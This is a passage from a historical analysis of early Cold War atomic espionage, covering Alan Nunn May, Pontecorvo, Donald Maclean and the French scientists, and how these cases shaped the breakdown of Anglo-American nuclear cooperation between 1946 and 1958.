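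The documents revealed a network of informants in Canadian government offices and laboratories, and an atomic scientist with the cover name "Alek", whom investigators soon identified as May. They also contained the arrangements for his next meeting, including fallback dates. He was to stand outside the British Museum in London on 7 October with a newspaper under his left arm.

Chadwick and the British ambassador wanted the Canadians to detain May before he left. The security services preferred to let him go home and see whom he met. Their plan failed because May never went to the museum. He later said that he had decided to end his involvement. But British intelligence had sent the Gouzenko papers straight to Kim Philby, who passed their contents to Moscow, so the Soviets also had good reason to stay away. Sharing the case among allies therefore probably deprived the investigators of their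 best chance of catching May's London contact.

Philby also knew that the only evidence against May came from Gouzenko and would not support a charge. May denied everything when Commander Leonard Burt of Scotland Yard questioned him on 15 February 1946. Five days later Burt mentioned the missed appointment, and May confessed. As with Fuchs, the confession was the only evidence prosecutors could use. May pleaded guilty under the Official Secrets Act on 1 May, and the judge sentenced him to ten years. After his release in December 1952, he said he had acted rightly.

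### The royal commission

On 5 February 1946, Canada's government appointed two Supreme Court judges, Robert Taschereau and Roy Kellock, to investigate the case. It became public within days. The police arrested 21 people and courts convicted 11, including Fred Rose, a member of parliament. The case also helped those in the US Congress who wanted a strict Atomic Energy Act that year.

Lawyers, politicians and civil liberties groups complained about the commission's methods. Under a secret wartime order, the police held suspects in barracks near Ottawa without charge and, at first, without lawyers or family visits. The judges questioned them under oath without telling them they could ask for protection against the use of their answers in court. The commission's reports then named people who had not yet been tried as having passed secrets. One of those accused, the economist Agatha Chapman,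 was acquitted at trial when the judge found that the prosecution had made no case.

Secrecy might have stopped the suspects from warning one another, but by February the Soviets had known about the defection for five months and had probably already warned anyone they wished to. The complaints also affect the commission's value as evidence. Its account of May is fairly reliable because his confession in London matched the embassy's telegrams, but its findings about people whom courts later acquitted are much weaker.

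The commission found no sign that anyone but May had disclosed atomic information. The others mostly passed on material about radar, explosives and similar subjects. Zabotin's officers tried to get more atomic information. Durnford Smith, a Canadian engineer, considered moving to uranium research but warned that the project chose its staff very carefully. Israel Halperin, whose notebook contained Fuchs's name, told his contact that uranium-235 was absolutely impossible to get. Counting all the Canadian suspects as atomic spies would therefore greatly overstate how badly Montreal leaked.

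### Bruno Pontecorvo

Pontecorvo had left Italy for Paris, where he worked under the communist physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie. In 1940 he escaped to the United States and worked for an oil company. He joined the British team in Montreal in early 1943 and took part in secret discussions in Chicago in 1944. The Americans were best placed to check his recent past, because he had spent 1941 and 1942 in their country. But he came into the project through Britain, so the Manhattan Project accepted a British assurance and the FBI had no authority to investigate him.

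The British check on Pontecorvo was thin. George Strauss, the Minister of Supply, told the House of Commons in 1950 that the main inquiry took place when Pontecorvo joined the project in Canada. That inquiry missed his communist relatives, including a brother and a sister. By the time the security services learned of them, he was working at Harwell and had arranged to leave for a post in Liverpool.

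In September 1950 Pontecorvo disappeared with his wife and three children through Sweden and Finland into the Soviet bloc. The next month Gordon Dean of the Atomic Energy Commission told reporters that "he is not our baby". Dean also believed that Pontecorvo had seen no classified material on his visits from Canada, but the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy contradicted this six months later.

The committee speculated that Pontecorvo might have betrayed reactor secrets from 1943 onward, but it conceded that he might have compromised nothing before he fled. A family of five could hardly have fled without Soviet help, so he was presumably in touch with Soviet officials by the summer of 1950, but that tells us little about what he did in 1943. He also had a reason to flee even if he was innocent, because he had communist relatives and had worked at the same laboratory as Fuchs, who had been convicted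 in March. The committee still ranked him as the second most damaging atomic betrayer, because the Soviet Union now had his knowledge and skills. His flight counts as a leak in 1950, but there is too little evidence to count him as a spy at Montreal.

### The French scientists

The loyalties of the French posed a different problem, which a search for communists would not have solved. In 1939 Joliot-Curie's group patented methods of controlling atomic energy. Halban and Kowarski were among the four scientists named on the patents, according to Voices of the Manhattan Project's *Philippe Halban's Interview*, a conversation with Halban's son. The group had assigned its rights to a French state agency, according to an excerpt from Groves's memoirs in Isegoria's *France acquired a bargaining power out of all proportion* (2025). When Halban fled to England in June 1940 with France's heavy water,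 Joliot-Curie had asked him to get the best terms he could for France. Halban therefore had obligations to France before Britain hired him, and France was not a member of the atomic partnership.

The first known disclosure came in July 1944, when General Charles de Gaulle visited Canada and Guéron told him the bare facts about the Manhattan Project. The French scientists had chosen him because he alone among them had not signed the British Official Secrets Act. Deliberately passing secrets to another state's leader was espionage in the broad sense, though the men involved probably saw it as a duty to an ally.

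Late in 1944 Halban met Joliot-Curie in liberated Paris, where he was supposed to give only the "barest outline" of the project. Groves's agents questioned him when he got back to London and concluded that he had revealed vital American information, confirming things Joliot-Curie could only have suspected. Halban maintained that he had given away no secrets. Groves was not a neutral source, because he resented Britain's dealings with the French, and his account does not list what Halban disclosed.

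In February 1945 Joliot-Curie told Sir John Anderson, the British minister responsible for the project, that France would have to turn to Russia if Britain and the United States did not eventually let it in. Groves believed that the leak had given France this bargaining power, though France must already have had some from the patents, its scientists and its position as an ally.

Even the project's British managers did not guard all its secrets equally strictly. When Kowarski left Montreal at the end of 1945, Cockcroft told him to take no written documents to France, but added that a little notebook could hardly count as one, and pointed to one of his own thick black books as an example. Kowarski then delivered his laboratory books, which contained data on reactors and plutonium, to the French embassy in London. Cockcroft had given this advice only months after listing for his government what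 May could have betrayed. The British intelligence service MI6 later concluded that Kowarski was neither a communist nor a sympathizer, so a better check of his politics would have made no difference.

### What Groves's limits achieved

Groves's limits on access seem to have protected the bomb's design. The royal commission concluded that nobody in Canada could have revealed how to make a bomb, because nobody there had the information. May was probably as willing as Fuchs to help the Soviets, and by some accounts he began at about the same time, but he never entered Los Alamos and had to guess at much of what Fuchs knew.

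The limits protected information about the reactors less well. Cockcroft listed what May knew, including the complete design of the Canadian heavy-water reactor and the construction of the American graphite reactor at Oak Ridge. It was also difficult to let a good physicist work on one reactor for weeks and keep him from learning about another. Cockcroft said that May had no official knowledge of Hanford but likely had "a pretty fair idea" of its reactors' power, dimensions and main difficulties. Groves likewise thought that May had probably learned about some of Hanford's technical problems at Argonne.

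Groves also could not control what happened to a document once it reached Montreal. If May's last account is true, American reports went from the laboratory's library to the Soviet embassy and back without anyone noticing. The laboratory produced its own secrets too, and Groves had no authority over them.

Groves's refusal of the visit in the spring of 1945 probably helped most. Angelov approached May at about that time, so the refusal kept May from spending a month at Argonne when he would have had someone to report to. It also did not depend on anyone's judgment of May's loyalty, because Groves's reason was that May already knew too much for one visitor. Chadwick had looked into May's character and misjudged it. The Americans had worried mainly about the foreigners at Montreal and refused Goldschmidt access, while May, who was British by birth, spent about eight weeks in Chicago.

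A host loses little by imposing a rule like this only when it can do without the visitor. As the Montreal Review of Books notes, the Montreal laboratory did not play a pivotal part in developing the bomb, so Groves lost little by refusing May another stay in Chicago. At Los Alamos, he wanted the British scientists' help with the weapon itself, and could not have kept Fuchs from the secrets without losing his work.

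## Leaks through liaison officials: Donald Maclean

Groves could keep May out of Chicago, but he had much less power over the partnership's liaison staff. An official with liaison access can find out how much material the partners have, what they plan and where they disagree, even if he never enters a weapons laboratory.

Every joint program creates posts of this kind. Governments that share scarce uranium have to agree on how much each gets, and someone has to draft the proposals, take the minutes and report home. Each government will want its own official to do this, because it is unlikely to trust a partner's clerk to record what it promised. The Combined Policy Committee, for example, had an American, a British and a Canadian secretary. A new member therefore usually brings at least one more official with liaison access, even if it sends no scientists.

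Compartmentalizing laboratories by technical subject does little to limit this access. A committee that allocates uranium among three countries needs figures from all of them, so its secretary sees totals that a spy in one laboratory could only guess.

### Maclean's route to the committee

Donald Maclean, the son of a British cabinet minister, became a Soviet agent in 1934, in his last year at Cambridge. His recruiter told him to give up politics and become a diplomat, and he entered the Foreign Office in 1935. Many people at Cambridge knew he was a communist, but Foreign Secretary Harold Macmillan told the House of Commons in 1955 that Maclean's college had given him an exceptionally good report that did not mention his politics. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, Macmillan then asked whether anyone in the 1930s would have barred a man from public service for communist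 sympathies as a student, and members called out "No."

From 1945 the Foreign Office checked its existing staff for adverse security records. The check found nothing about Maclean's early politics, so Britain had even less on file against him than against Fuchs.

Maclean arrived at the British embassy in Washington in the spring of 1944. Robert Cecil, a fellow diplomat, recalled that Maclean took over difficult work from colleagues who were ill or on leave, which brought him close to the papers that Soviet intelligence wanted. Time's *Great Britain The Missing Spies* reports that almost all secret documents on the allied effort between 1944 and 1948 passed through his hands. That is probably an exaggeration, but a hard-working embassy official does see papers on many subjects.

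His atomic work came later. Herbert Morrison, Foreign Secretary when Maclean fled, told Parliament that Maclean had dealt with atomic matters from January 1947 to August 1948 (Hansard, 1951). Maclean was the committee's British secretary during this period.

### What he could see

The Department of State's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947), which Maclean signed with his Canadian counterpart, illustrate what the job involved. Robert Lovett, the Acting Secretary of State, chaired the meeting on 10 December 1947. Those present included the American Secretary of Defense, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission and the British and Canadian ambassadors.

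Lovett told them that raw materials, mainly uranium, were of "real and urgent importance" to the United States. He wanted the partners to agree on what to do with any material that existing projects did not immediately need. He also hoped to end most of the wartime agreements, which he blamed for needless quarrels. The talks led to a new agreement in January 1948. A Soviet reader of these minutes would have learned that the Americans were anxious about uranium and that the three allies disagreed about what they had promised one another.

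The minutes also recorded Lovett's view that there was little if any hope of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which was negotiating international control of atomic energy, resolving its differences with the Soviet Union and Poland. Soviet diplomats took part in those negotiations, so advance word of the American view could have been useful to them within days.

Maclean, a Soviet agent, was one of the committee's secretaries when it discussed what information the partners might exchange. David Lilienthal, the chairman of the American commission, named radiological safety and chemical extraction as possible subjects. The British ambassador described the cover stories that would explain why so many British atomic officials were in the United States at once. The committee also discussed what to say if news of the talks leaked to the press.

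Maclean probably saw papers on declassification too. Only a month earlier, the three governments had held the declassification conference that Fuchs attended. The December minutes do not mention it, but as the committee's British secretary, Maclean would normally have handled such papers. From them, Moscow would have learned which information the partners meant to publish and which they still thought worth protecting.

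Time reports that Maclean also had a pass that admitted him to the Atomic Energy Commission's offices "at any time of day or night". This was much less restrictive than the passes that British visitors to Columbia had needed during the war, but it did not by itself give him access to the commission's files. John Ashbrook, a Republican congressman, ignored this difference. In *The State Department*, a statement in the Congressional Record, Ashbrook (1967) claimed that Maclean's post gave him nearly unlimited access to the files, but he named no file that Maclean had opened. He also said that Maclean arrived in Washington in November 1950, but Maclean was working in London then.

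### Identification and escape

In January 1949 the British learned from Venona that some of their information had reached the Soviet Union a few years earlier. By Macmillan's account, about 6,000 people could have been the source, and the Security Service took two years to narrow them down to one. The decisive clue was a cable from June 1944, in which Soviet intelligence reported that an agent with the cover name "Homer" was about to travel to New York, where his wife was staying with her mother and expecting a baby. Maclean's American wife fit this description.

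Codebreakers did not read this cable until April 1951. Maclean had left Washington for Cairo in 1948, where he drank heavily and broke down in 1950. The Foreign Office blamed overwork, gave him five months of medical treatment, and then put him in charge of its American Department in London. Macmillan maintained that the department dealt mainly with Latin America and that its work on the United States was largely routine.

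The case against Maclean was circumstantial, so investigators needed a confession, as they had with Fuchs and May. They watched him in London to gather material for an interview, but did not follow him to his country home, where he was more likely to notice them. Morrison approved the interrogation on 25 May 1951. That evening Guy Burgess, another diplomat whom the Soviets had recruited at Cambridge, collected Maclean from his house, and they took a ferry to France. Under British law, officials could not have stopped Maclean from leaving because they could not charge him.

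Philby, another Soviet agent, had probably done most to make the escape possible. He was then Britain's liaison with American intelligence in Washington. The two countries had to share evidence to find the leak in the embassy, and they shared it through him, so he could follow much of the investigation. In 1955 Macmillan told Parliament that no evidence connected Philby with a warning. According to CFJC Today's *RCMP feared traitor Kim Philby knew ‘most interesting’ Canadian secrets*, the government conceded in 1963 that he had warned Maclean through Burgess.

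### The dispute over the damage

Fuchs and May confessed, so investigators could compare each man's admissions with the information he had seen. Because nobody interrogated Maclean, officials assessing the damage could do little more than list his opportunities to obtain secrets.

Morrison gave Parliament the British assessment on 26 June 1951, saying that Maclean had dealt with the political aspects of atomic energy and "had no access to confidential technical information". The American assessment was similar in tone. Canada Declassified's *Two of the Cambridge Five*, a guide to the Canadian file on the case, reports the State Department's conclusion that what Maclean could see in 1947 and 1948 would have greatly interested the Soviets at the time, but that the field had since changed so much that the information would no longer help them appreciably. The guide takes this from a telegram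 that the Canadian ambassador in Washington also sent on 26 June, according to the catalogue entry for Canada Declassified's *Canadian Ambassador to the US to SSEA, Information on MacLean* (1951).

The State Department's conclusion offers limited reassurance because it concerned only what the information was worth in 1951. Figures on uranium supply and negotiating positions lose value quickly, but a government that gets them in time can act on them. The Soviet Union had three years to do so before anyone suspected Maclean.

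Morrison's statement may also have been narrower than it seemed. Canada Declassified's *The Disappearance of Two British Diplomats* describes Maclean as privy to "restricted data". In American law, this term covered the production of fissile material as well as weapon design. An official could therefore see restricted data about quantities without learning how to build anything, and Morrison may not have counted such figures as technical.

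British statements on the case also deserve some caution. The Independent quotes notes of a Cabinet discussion in which the Foreign Secretary told his colleagues that "we don't know, one way or the other" whether the two men had spied. He had approved Maclean's interrogation on the day of the flight, so he at least knew of a serious suspicion. In 1955 the government published a white paper on the affair, and Lord Elton asked how it was consistent with earlier assurances. According to Hansard (1955), the paper disclosed serious misconduct, excessive drinking and grave suspicion, whereas ministers had spoken in 1952 of Maclean's distinguished career. None of this proves that Morrison was wrong about technical information, and no one seems to have produced evidence that Maclean saw a weapon design.

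Critics argued that he could have done great harm without one. Ashbrook pointed out that the United States was buying up uranium because it thought the world's supply was limited. He wrote that Maclean "could have, and probably did" tell the Soviets where the allies were buying and how much. Ashbrook added that Maclean could have revealed an American method of using low-grade ore. Soviet planners would then have known that their country could make bombs even if the Americans bought all the rich ore.

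Uranium figures could also help a rival estimate how many bombs the Americans had. About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, so a metric ton contains about 7 kilograms of it. An analyst who knew how many tons the Americans had received, what share of the uranium-235 their plants could extract, and how many kilograms a bomb needed could calculate the largest number of uranium bombs they could have made. He would multiply the tons by 7 and by the share extracted, then divide by the kilograms per bomb. A similar calculation works for plutonium, using the amount the reactors produced per ton of uranium.

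Soviet analysts had other sources for some of these numbers. Fuchs knew how much material a bomb needed, and May had reported that one plant in Tennessee produced 400 grams of uranium-235 a day, which would come to about 146 kilograms a year. The analysts could have checked both against Maclean's figures.

But such an estimate would have given only an upper limit. The real stockpile might have been far smaller, because ore can sit in storage for months, plants break down, and finished material still has to be made into working weapons. A direct figure for plutonium would have been much better, and some accounts credit Maclean with supplying one. If he did, the critics are right that he revealed one of the most important American secrets of the period, and he needed no technical training to do it.

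### What he passed to Moscow

Venona is the best evidence that Maclean passed on secrets, but the cables that draw on "Homer" date from 1944 and 1945, before his atomic work began in 1947. One of them reports a message from Churchill to Roosevelt about the planned invasion of southern France. By 1947, Soviet cables were no longer vulnerable to decryption. There is good evidence that Maclean was a spy and had access to atomic secrets, but no decrypted cable shows him passing on anything from the Combined Policy Committee.

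The other main evidence came from Vladimir Petrov, a Soviet intelligence officer who defected in Australia in 1954. In testimony that Ashbrook quotes, Petrov said a colleague, Filipp Kislitsyn, had told him about running a one-man section in Moscow that held only material from Maclean and Burgess. There was a great deal of it, and much of it had not been translated or sent to the ministries concerned. Petrov's account was second-hand, and he did not say how much of the material concerned atomic energy.

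One official American appraisal nevertheless concluded that all information on the three countries' atomic planning up to Maclean's defection "undoubtedly reached Soviet hands". "Undoubtedly" is too strong, because it assumes that an agent hands over everything he sees, but Maclean very probably did pass on the committee's business. MI5 judged that he had been a Soviet agent since the 1930s, according to the National Archives' catalogue entry for *Donald Maclean*, and there is no sign that he stopped while he was in Washington. His weekly trips to New York also gave him regular chances to meet a contact away from the embassy. He therefore counts as a proven spy among partner personnel, but only as a very probable leaker of atomic secrets.

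### Whether anyone could have limited his access

The Americans could have kept totals out of the committee's papers and told each partner only about its own share. But they wanted Britain and Canada to agree on where spare uranium should go, and a government will usually ask why its ally needs the material before giving it up. They could also have escorted Maclean inside the commission's building, which would have taken very little effort.

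A better inquiry in London might have stopped him. Britain's positive vetting, introduced in 1952, included a check of an officer's school and university years, which would easily have revealed Maclean's communism. Macmillan reported that the Foreign Service had vetted about 900 cases by 1955. Four officers had left over their politics, and about six more had resigned or moved to less sensitive work. These officers, roughly one case in 90, were not necessarily spies.

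Knowing Maclean personally was a poor substitute for such an inquiry. Peter Dwyer, who represented British intelligence in Washington before Philby, knew Maclean well at work and socially. Dwyer later advised the Canadian government on security, and after Maclean fled, he thought it "very probable" that Maclean had been a Soviet agent of "exceptional value". Canada had also dealt with Philby, because he was accredited to Ottawa as well as Washington. When Britain confirmed in 1963 that Philby had been a spy, Canada's foreign ministry and the RCMP had to review what they had discussed with him more than a decade earlier.

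## Shutting a partner out: Anglo-American nuclear relations, 1945–1958

A host state that cannot vet its partner's people can stop sharing with the partner altogether, as the United States did with Britain. Congress outlawed most atomic exchange with other countries in 1946, and American weapon designers did not work closely with British ones again until 1958. Investigators exposed May, Fuchs and Maclean during those years, but the timing alone does not prove that the spies caused the break.

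The dates fit parts of two explanations for the break in nuclear cooperation. One is that the spy cases caused or prolonged it. The other is that Congress wanted an American monopoly anyway, knew nothing of what Roosevelt and Truman had promised Britain, and used espionage as a pretext.

### The promises and the first refusal

At Hyde Park, New York, on 19 September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration should continue after the defeat of Japan until both governments agreed to end it. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, Roosevelt never told any member of his government about the agreement. On 16 November 1945, Truman signed a memorandum with Attlee and Mackenzie King that called for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy.

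Truman had probably known of the Canadian spy ring for two months by then. CrimeReads reports that J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI director, sent him an urgent message on 12 September, after Gouzenko's defection. Truman still signed, though he may have thought he was promising very little. He later told Attlee that the phrase covered only basic scientific information and did not oblige the United States to help Britain build plants.

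The exchange of information had largely failed before Congress passed any law. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, describes how the Combined Policy Committee tried to write a replacement for the Quebec Agreement. The American members warned that the United Nations Charter might require them to register the new agreement, and that publicity could upset the negotiations on international control. Britain then announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium. The Americans doubted that they should help put such plants in a country so exposed to attack. By April 1946 the British were complaining that they were not getting the information they needed, and the talks stopped.

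Arneson does not list espionage among the reasons. This is weak evidence that it was not one, because diplomats in a formal meeting may not have wanted to accuse an ally of harboring spies. But the objections he does list would have applied even if every British scientist had been loyal.

Canada's position supports the view that the Americans' main worry was British plutonium, not espionage. In *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman* (1946), Acheson reported that Attlee had urged Mackenzie King to take a strong line on what the November promise meant, and that King had declined. The Canadian embassy wrote instead that Canada had always given the Americans full information, and that an American official was permanently stationed at its reactor site at Chalk River. The spy ring had operated in Canada, so if espionage had been the main worry, the Americans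 would probably have been at least as wary of the Canadians as of the British. The one known atomic spy in the ring was British, however, which weakens the comparison a little.

### The McMahon Act

Senator McMahon introduced his atomic energy bill on 20 December 1945. It originally allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries. According to a history from Y-12, the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Groves opposed the bill because he considered it too weak on security and because it took the atomic program away from the Army.

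The spy ring became public in February 1946, while the bill was still before the Senate. Brown argues that the news strengthened opponents of any international exchange, and that May's arrest cast doubt on the reliability of the scientists who favored it. The title of the bill's tenth section changed from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". The Senate passed the bill unanimously in June, the House passed it by 265 votes to 79 in July, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

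Section 10 of the US *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* prohibited any exchange of information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It also created the category of restricted data, which covered weapons, fissile material and power generation. The Atomic Energy Commission could release such data only if it judged that publication would not harm the common defense and security. Anyone who passed on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment if the jury recommended it. A separate section made it unlawful to take part, even indirectly, in producing fissile material outside the United States.

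Section 10 made no exception for the wartime partners. But it required the Commission to control restricted data in a way that would "assure the common defense and security", and officials later used this phrase as a loophole.

The effect of the spy news on the law is hard to measure. The news came early enough to influence the bill, which did become stricter. But the Senate's unanimous vote suggests that keeping the bomb American already had broad support.

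Congress also passed the Act without knowing what the United States had promised. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan 1969), the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, reports that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy first heard of the uranium arrangements on 5 May 1947, nine months after the Act became law. Senator Tom Connally was astonished to learn that the British knew how to make a bomb. A week later Acheson told the committee that the Quebec Agreement gave Britain a veto over the bomb's use. Hewlett and Duncan worked from classified files, though by Hewlett's own account officials could change the text.

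Congress broke the partnership only partly because nobody had told it the facts. When the Republican senators Hickenlooper and Arthur Vandenberg learned what had been promised, they were outraged and wanted to get out of the agreement. They suggested making Britain give up its share of Congolese uranium in return for financial help.

### The 1948 agreement

The Americans returned to negotiations because they needed uranium. Under an arrangement from July 1946, Britain received half of the new ore the partners bought and had far more than it could use, while the American plants were short. Britain wanted technical information in return. Roger Makins, a British diplomat, told Acheson early in 1947 that the information would save his country time, money and effort on problems the Americans had already solved, though Britain could do without it.

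The Commission's lawyers argued that an exchange could be legal if it made the United States safer, and that the military could certify this. On 7 January 1948 the three governments approved a new agreement, called a *modus vivendi*. Edmund Gullion, the State Department official who suggested the name, knew that diplomats used it mostly for adversaries who had to get along, and privately thought it accurate. The agreement replaced the Quebec Agreement, so the United States no longer needed British consent to use the bomb. All of the Congo's production for 1948 and 1949 would go to the United States, which could also draw on the British stockpile if it needed more. Britain and Canada got access to nine areas of information, including health and safety, research with isotopes, and the design of power reactors fueled with natural uranium.

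Two Soviet agents took part in this work on the British side. Fuchs attended the declassification conference of November 1947, which American officials also used to find out what the British wanted to know. Maclean sat on the six-man group that drafted the principles of future cooperation. Cutting off technical information had left the liaison channel open, and the effort to repair relations gave Maclean more to report.

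The exchange ran into trouble within months, for reasons other than espionage. On 19 March 1948 Maclean told Gullion that Britain was developing atomic weapons and would soon announce it. American scientists who visited Harwell that spring found that the British were planning reactors better suited to making plutonium than electricity. Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, argued that American help would now go toward British bombs. His colleagues answered that the negotiators had always known Britain might build them.

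Then Strauss learned that the Commission's staff had authorized Cyril Smith, a British-born metallurgist and adviser to the Commission, to discuss the "basic metallurgy of plutonium" at Harwell. Sumner Pike, the acting chairman, spent 12 August trying to reach Smith by telephone and cable. Smith was touring Scotland and the Lake District with his family and had not yet been to Harwell, but Hickenlooper and Vandenberg were furious. Hewlett and Duncan describe the exchange program as almost in shambles afterward.

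Fear of leaks played some part in this quarrel. Strauss warned that information could escape from Britain or that an invader could capture it there. In September 1948 Donald Carpenter, who represented the military on atomic matters, told F. Neville Woodward, the head of the British scientific mission, that some Americans thought data given to Britain might reach Moscow. Woodward replied that his government had more than once invited the Americans to review its security precautions, and that they had never accepted.

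Fuchs was then at Harwell and still meeting his Soviet contact, so the worry was correct and it is unfair to call espionage merely a pretext. But officials who saw British security as the main obstacle would probably have accepted the invitation. That month the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that a close partnership on weapons should require Britain to have no stockpiles of fissile material or weapons plants at home, and better vetting would not have met that demand.

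### The talks of 1949 and Fuchs's arrest

By early 1949 many American officials thought the partial exchange of information was not working. A group that Oppenheimer hosted at Princeton in January favored a full exchange, including on weapons. In return, the partners would put their plants wherever strategy required. The group reasoned that helping the British would not affect how soon the Soviets built a bomb. It evidently did not consider leaks through Britain a serious danger.

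Truman approved a similar policy that spring, but Congress resisted. Vandenberg told a meeting at Blair House in July that the United States was bailing out the British yet again. The Joint Committee held an angry session six days later. In early September, American aircraft detected debris from the first Soviet atomic test. By October even Hickenlooper was satisfied with Acheson's account of the talks, partly because Acheson had consulted the committee and partly because the monopoly Hickenlooper wanted to protect was gone.

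The proposals were far-reaching. On 2 December Carroll Wilson, the Commission's general manager, assured two British scientists that there would be no closed areas and that British staff would work in all parts of the American program. In its reply of 29 December, Britain offered to limit itself to two production reactors and a small enrichment plant, and to merge its weapons work with the American effort for three years. It would send plutonium to the United States in exchange for finished weapons, some of which it would keep in Britain.

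On 2 November, three of the Commission's five members had discussed an FBI letter about a British investigation of an unnamed suspect in atomic espionage. The talks still went ahead on 28 November.

On 2 February 1950, Strauss told his colleagues that Fuchs had confessed, and the news ended the talks. Acheson later wrote that they went into a "deep freezer" for the rest of his time in office. The timing strongly supports the view that spies kept the partners apart. Two weeks before the arrest, State Department officials had counted only two major disagreements, over whether Britain could build more plants and how to treat civilian uses.

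Whether Congress would have accepted the deal is much less certain. The commissioners had reacted coolly to the British reply, and the Joint Committee had not yet considered it. Hewlett and Duncan conclude that close cooperation was doubtful even without Fuchs. This seems about right, though the Soviet test had improved the chances of an agreement. One was probably still possible until the Fuchs case ruled it out.

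Some exchange continued after Fuchs's confession. Brown writes that the confession terminated the *modus vivendi*, but Arneson, in a memorandum he apparently wrote for the Bermuda conference of December 1953, stated that the arrangement still governed relations. Uranium and information in the nine agreed areas were still moving under it, though the information moved more slowly than Britain wanted.

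### From the arrest to the 1958 agreement

Further cases followed while the talks were suspended. After Pontecorvo disappeared in 1950, the British government designed its inquiry to avoid more damage to nuclear negotiations with the Americans. Maclean's flight in May 1951 strained relations further. Nunn May's early release from prison at the end of 1952 also angered Washington, where officials already thought his sentence too mild.

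Churchill visited Washington in January 1952 hoping to shame the Truman administration into sharing, but got nothing tangible. That October, Britain tested its own plutonium bomb off Australia. The Americans exploded a thermonuclear device a month later, putting Britain behind again.

President Eisenhower thought the 1946 Act treated allies unreasonably. Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act in 1954, which let the government tell allies about the size, weight, power and effects of American weapons so that the allies could plan for their use. The new act still barred sharing their designs. Strauss, by then Eisenhower's adviser on atomic affairs, was consistently less willing to share than the president.

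In 1956 the US Air Force decided to show the Royal Air Force some of its targeting plans, but the Suez crisis interrupted the negotiations. The Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellites in late 1957, and the Americans suddenly felt vulnerable. Macmillan, now prime minister, wrote to Eisenhower suggesting that they pool their efforts. Britain tested a true hydrogen bomb that November. Congress amended the law the next summer, and on 3 July 1958 the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which allowed them to exchange weapon designs and nuclear materials.

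Concerns about espionage do little to explain why the exclusion ended. Britain had introduced positive vetting, which presumably helped its case, but it had not yet exposed Philby. The 1958 amendment allowed the United States to share design information only with allies that had made substantial progress on their own atomic weapons, and only Britain met this test. The Americans readmitted a partner that already had most of the secrets and could offer useful work in return, at a time when they were worried about falling behind.

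The dates suggest that the desire for a monopoly and the fear of exposed plants were the main causes of the 1946 break. Spy cases made the law stricter, stopped the most promising attempt to restore cooperation, and probably prolonged Britain's exclusion by some years.

### What exclusion cost

Britain built its own reactors, enrichment plant and weapons laboratory. When Churchill returned to office in 1951, he learned that Attlee's government had spent roughly £100 million on the project without Parliament noticing. Much of this work repeated what the Americans had already done. Fakley writes that when the two countries compared their weapons in 1958, after 11 years of separate development, the technologies turned out to be "remarkably similar".

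The exclusion did not cause all of this cost. Britain had begun planning for plutonium production in September 1945, almost a year before the McMahon Act. When ministers secretly decided to build a bomb in January 1947, Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly and wanted a "bloody Union Jack" on the weapon. Such a government would have wanted some program of its own even with full access to American work. The 1949 negotiations suggest how much of that program Britain might have given up. American visitors that November found two British reactors too far along to sensibly cancel, but thought Britain could still drop a third reactor and reduce its enrichment plant to a pilot plant.

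Shutting Britain out also hurt the United States. American officials had wanted few atomic plants in Britain because they thought plants there would be vulnerable. Britain had offered limits in December 1949, but the talks collapsed, and the Americans had no agreement holding Britain to them. British planners also had little idea how American bombers based in their country would operate in a war, which made it hard to prepare their own defenses.

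Exclusion also created a security risk. It kept British staff away from American files, but they went on to learn or rediscover how to build bombs in Britain. More people could therefore give a weapon design to Moscow, and the United States had no say in who they were. Britain could build bombs without American help partly because it had scientists with experience from Los Alamos. Shutting out a weaker partner may not create the same risk, because that partner can do little alone.

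### What exclusion protected

Excluding a partner protects a secret only if the partner would otherwise have received it, a spy on the partner's side would have passed it on, and the rival could not have got it elsewhere. The wartime secrets did not meet these conditions, because Fuchs had described the plutonium bomb to the Soviets in 1945, a year before Congress passed the McMahon Act. The scare over plutonium metallurgy in August 1948 also came too late to matter much. The Soviet Union tested a plutonium bomb a year later, so it must already have known most of what Smith could have discussed.

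Exclusion more plausibly protected American work done between 1946 and early 1949. Fuchs, the head of theoretical physics at Harwell, was still meeting his contact in London for most of that time, and under a full partnership he could have expected to see new American designs. In the spring of 1948 the United States tested bombs that used scarce fissile material more efficiently. Exclusion probably kept the results from Fuchs, although Los Alamos was already considering some of the ideas before he left. This is the strongest argument for the McMahon Act as a security measure. It worked against a spy whom nobody had identified, as Groves's refusal to let May visit Chicago again had done.

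It is more doubtful that exclusion protected the secret of the hydrogen bomb. American scientists found the key to a practical design in early 1951, a year after Fuchs's arrest, and exclusion kept British scientists from learning of it. But no Soviet spy is known to have worked among Britain's weapon designers in those years, so exclusion may not have prevented a leak. Any protection was brief, because Soviet scientists tested their own thermonuclear weapon in August 1953 and a more advanced one in 1955.

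Exclusion did almost nothing to protect the secrets that passed through liaison staff. The United States still needed Congolese uranium, so it had to keep telling British officials how much it required. In the negotiations of December 1947, the Americans gave high and low estimates of their needs, based on how many reactors and enrichment plants they expected to run. These figures went to the committee where Maclean was the British secretary.

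### The Australian cut-off

The United States treated Australia differently from Britain at about the same time. Venona decrypts showed that someone in Australia's Department of External Affairs had given the Soviet embassy in Canberra secret documents, including British papers on postwar strategy. In early 1948 the head of MI5, Sir Percy Sillitoe, flew to Australia with Roger Hollis to warn the prime minister, Ben Chifley. They used a cover story to protect Venona, which made the warning harder to believe. In mid-1948 the Americans stopped sending Australia classified information.

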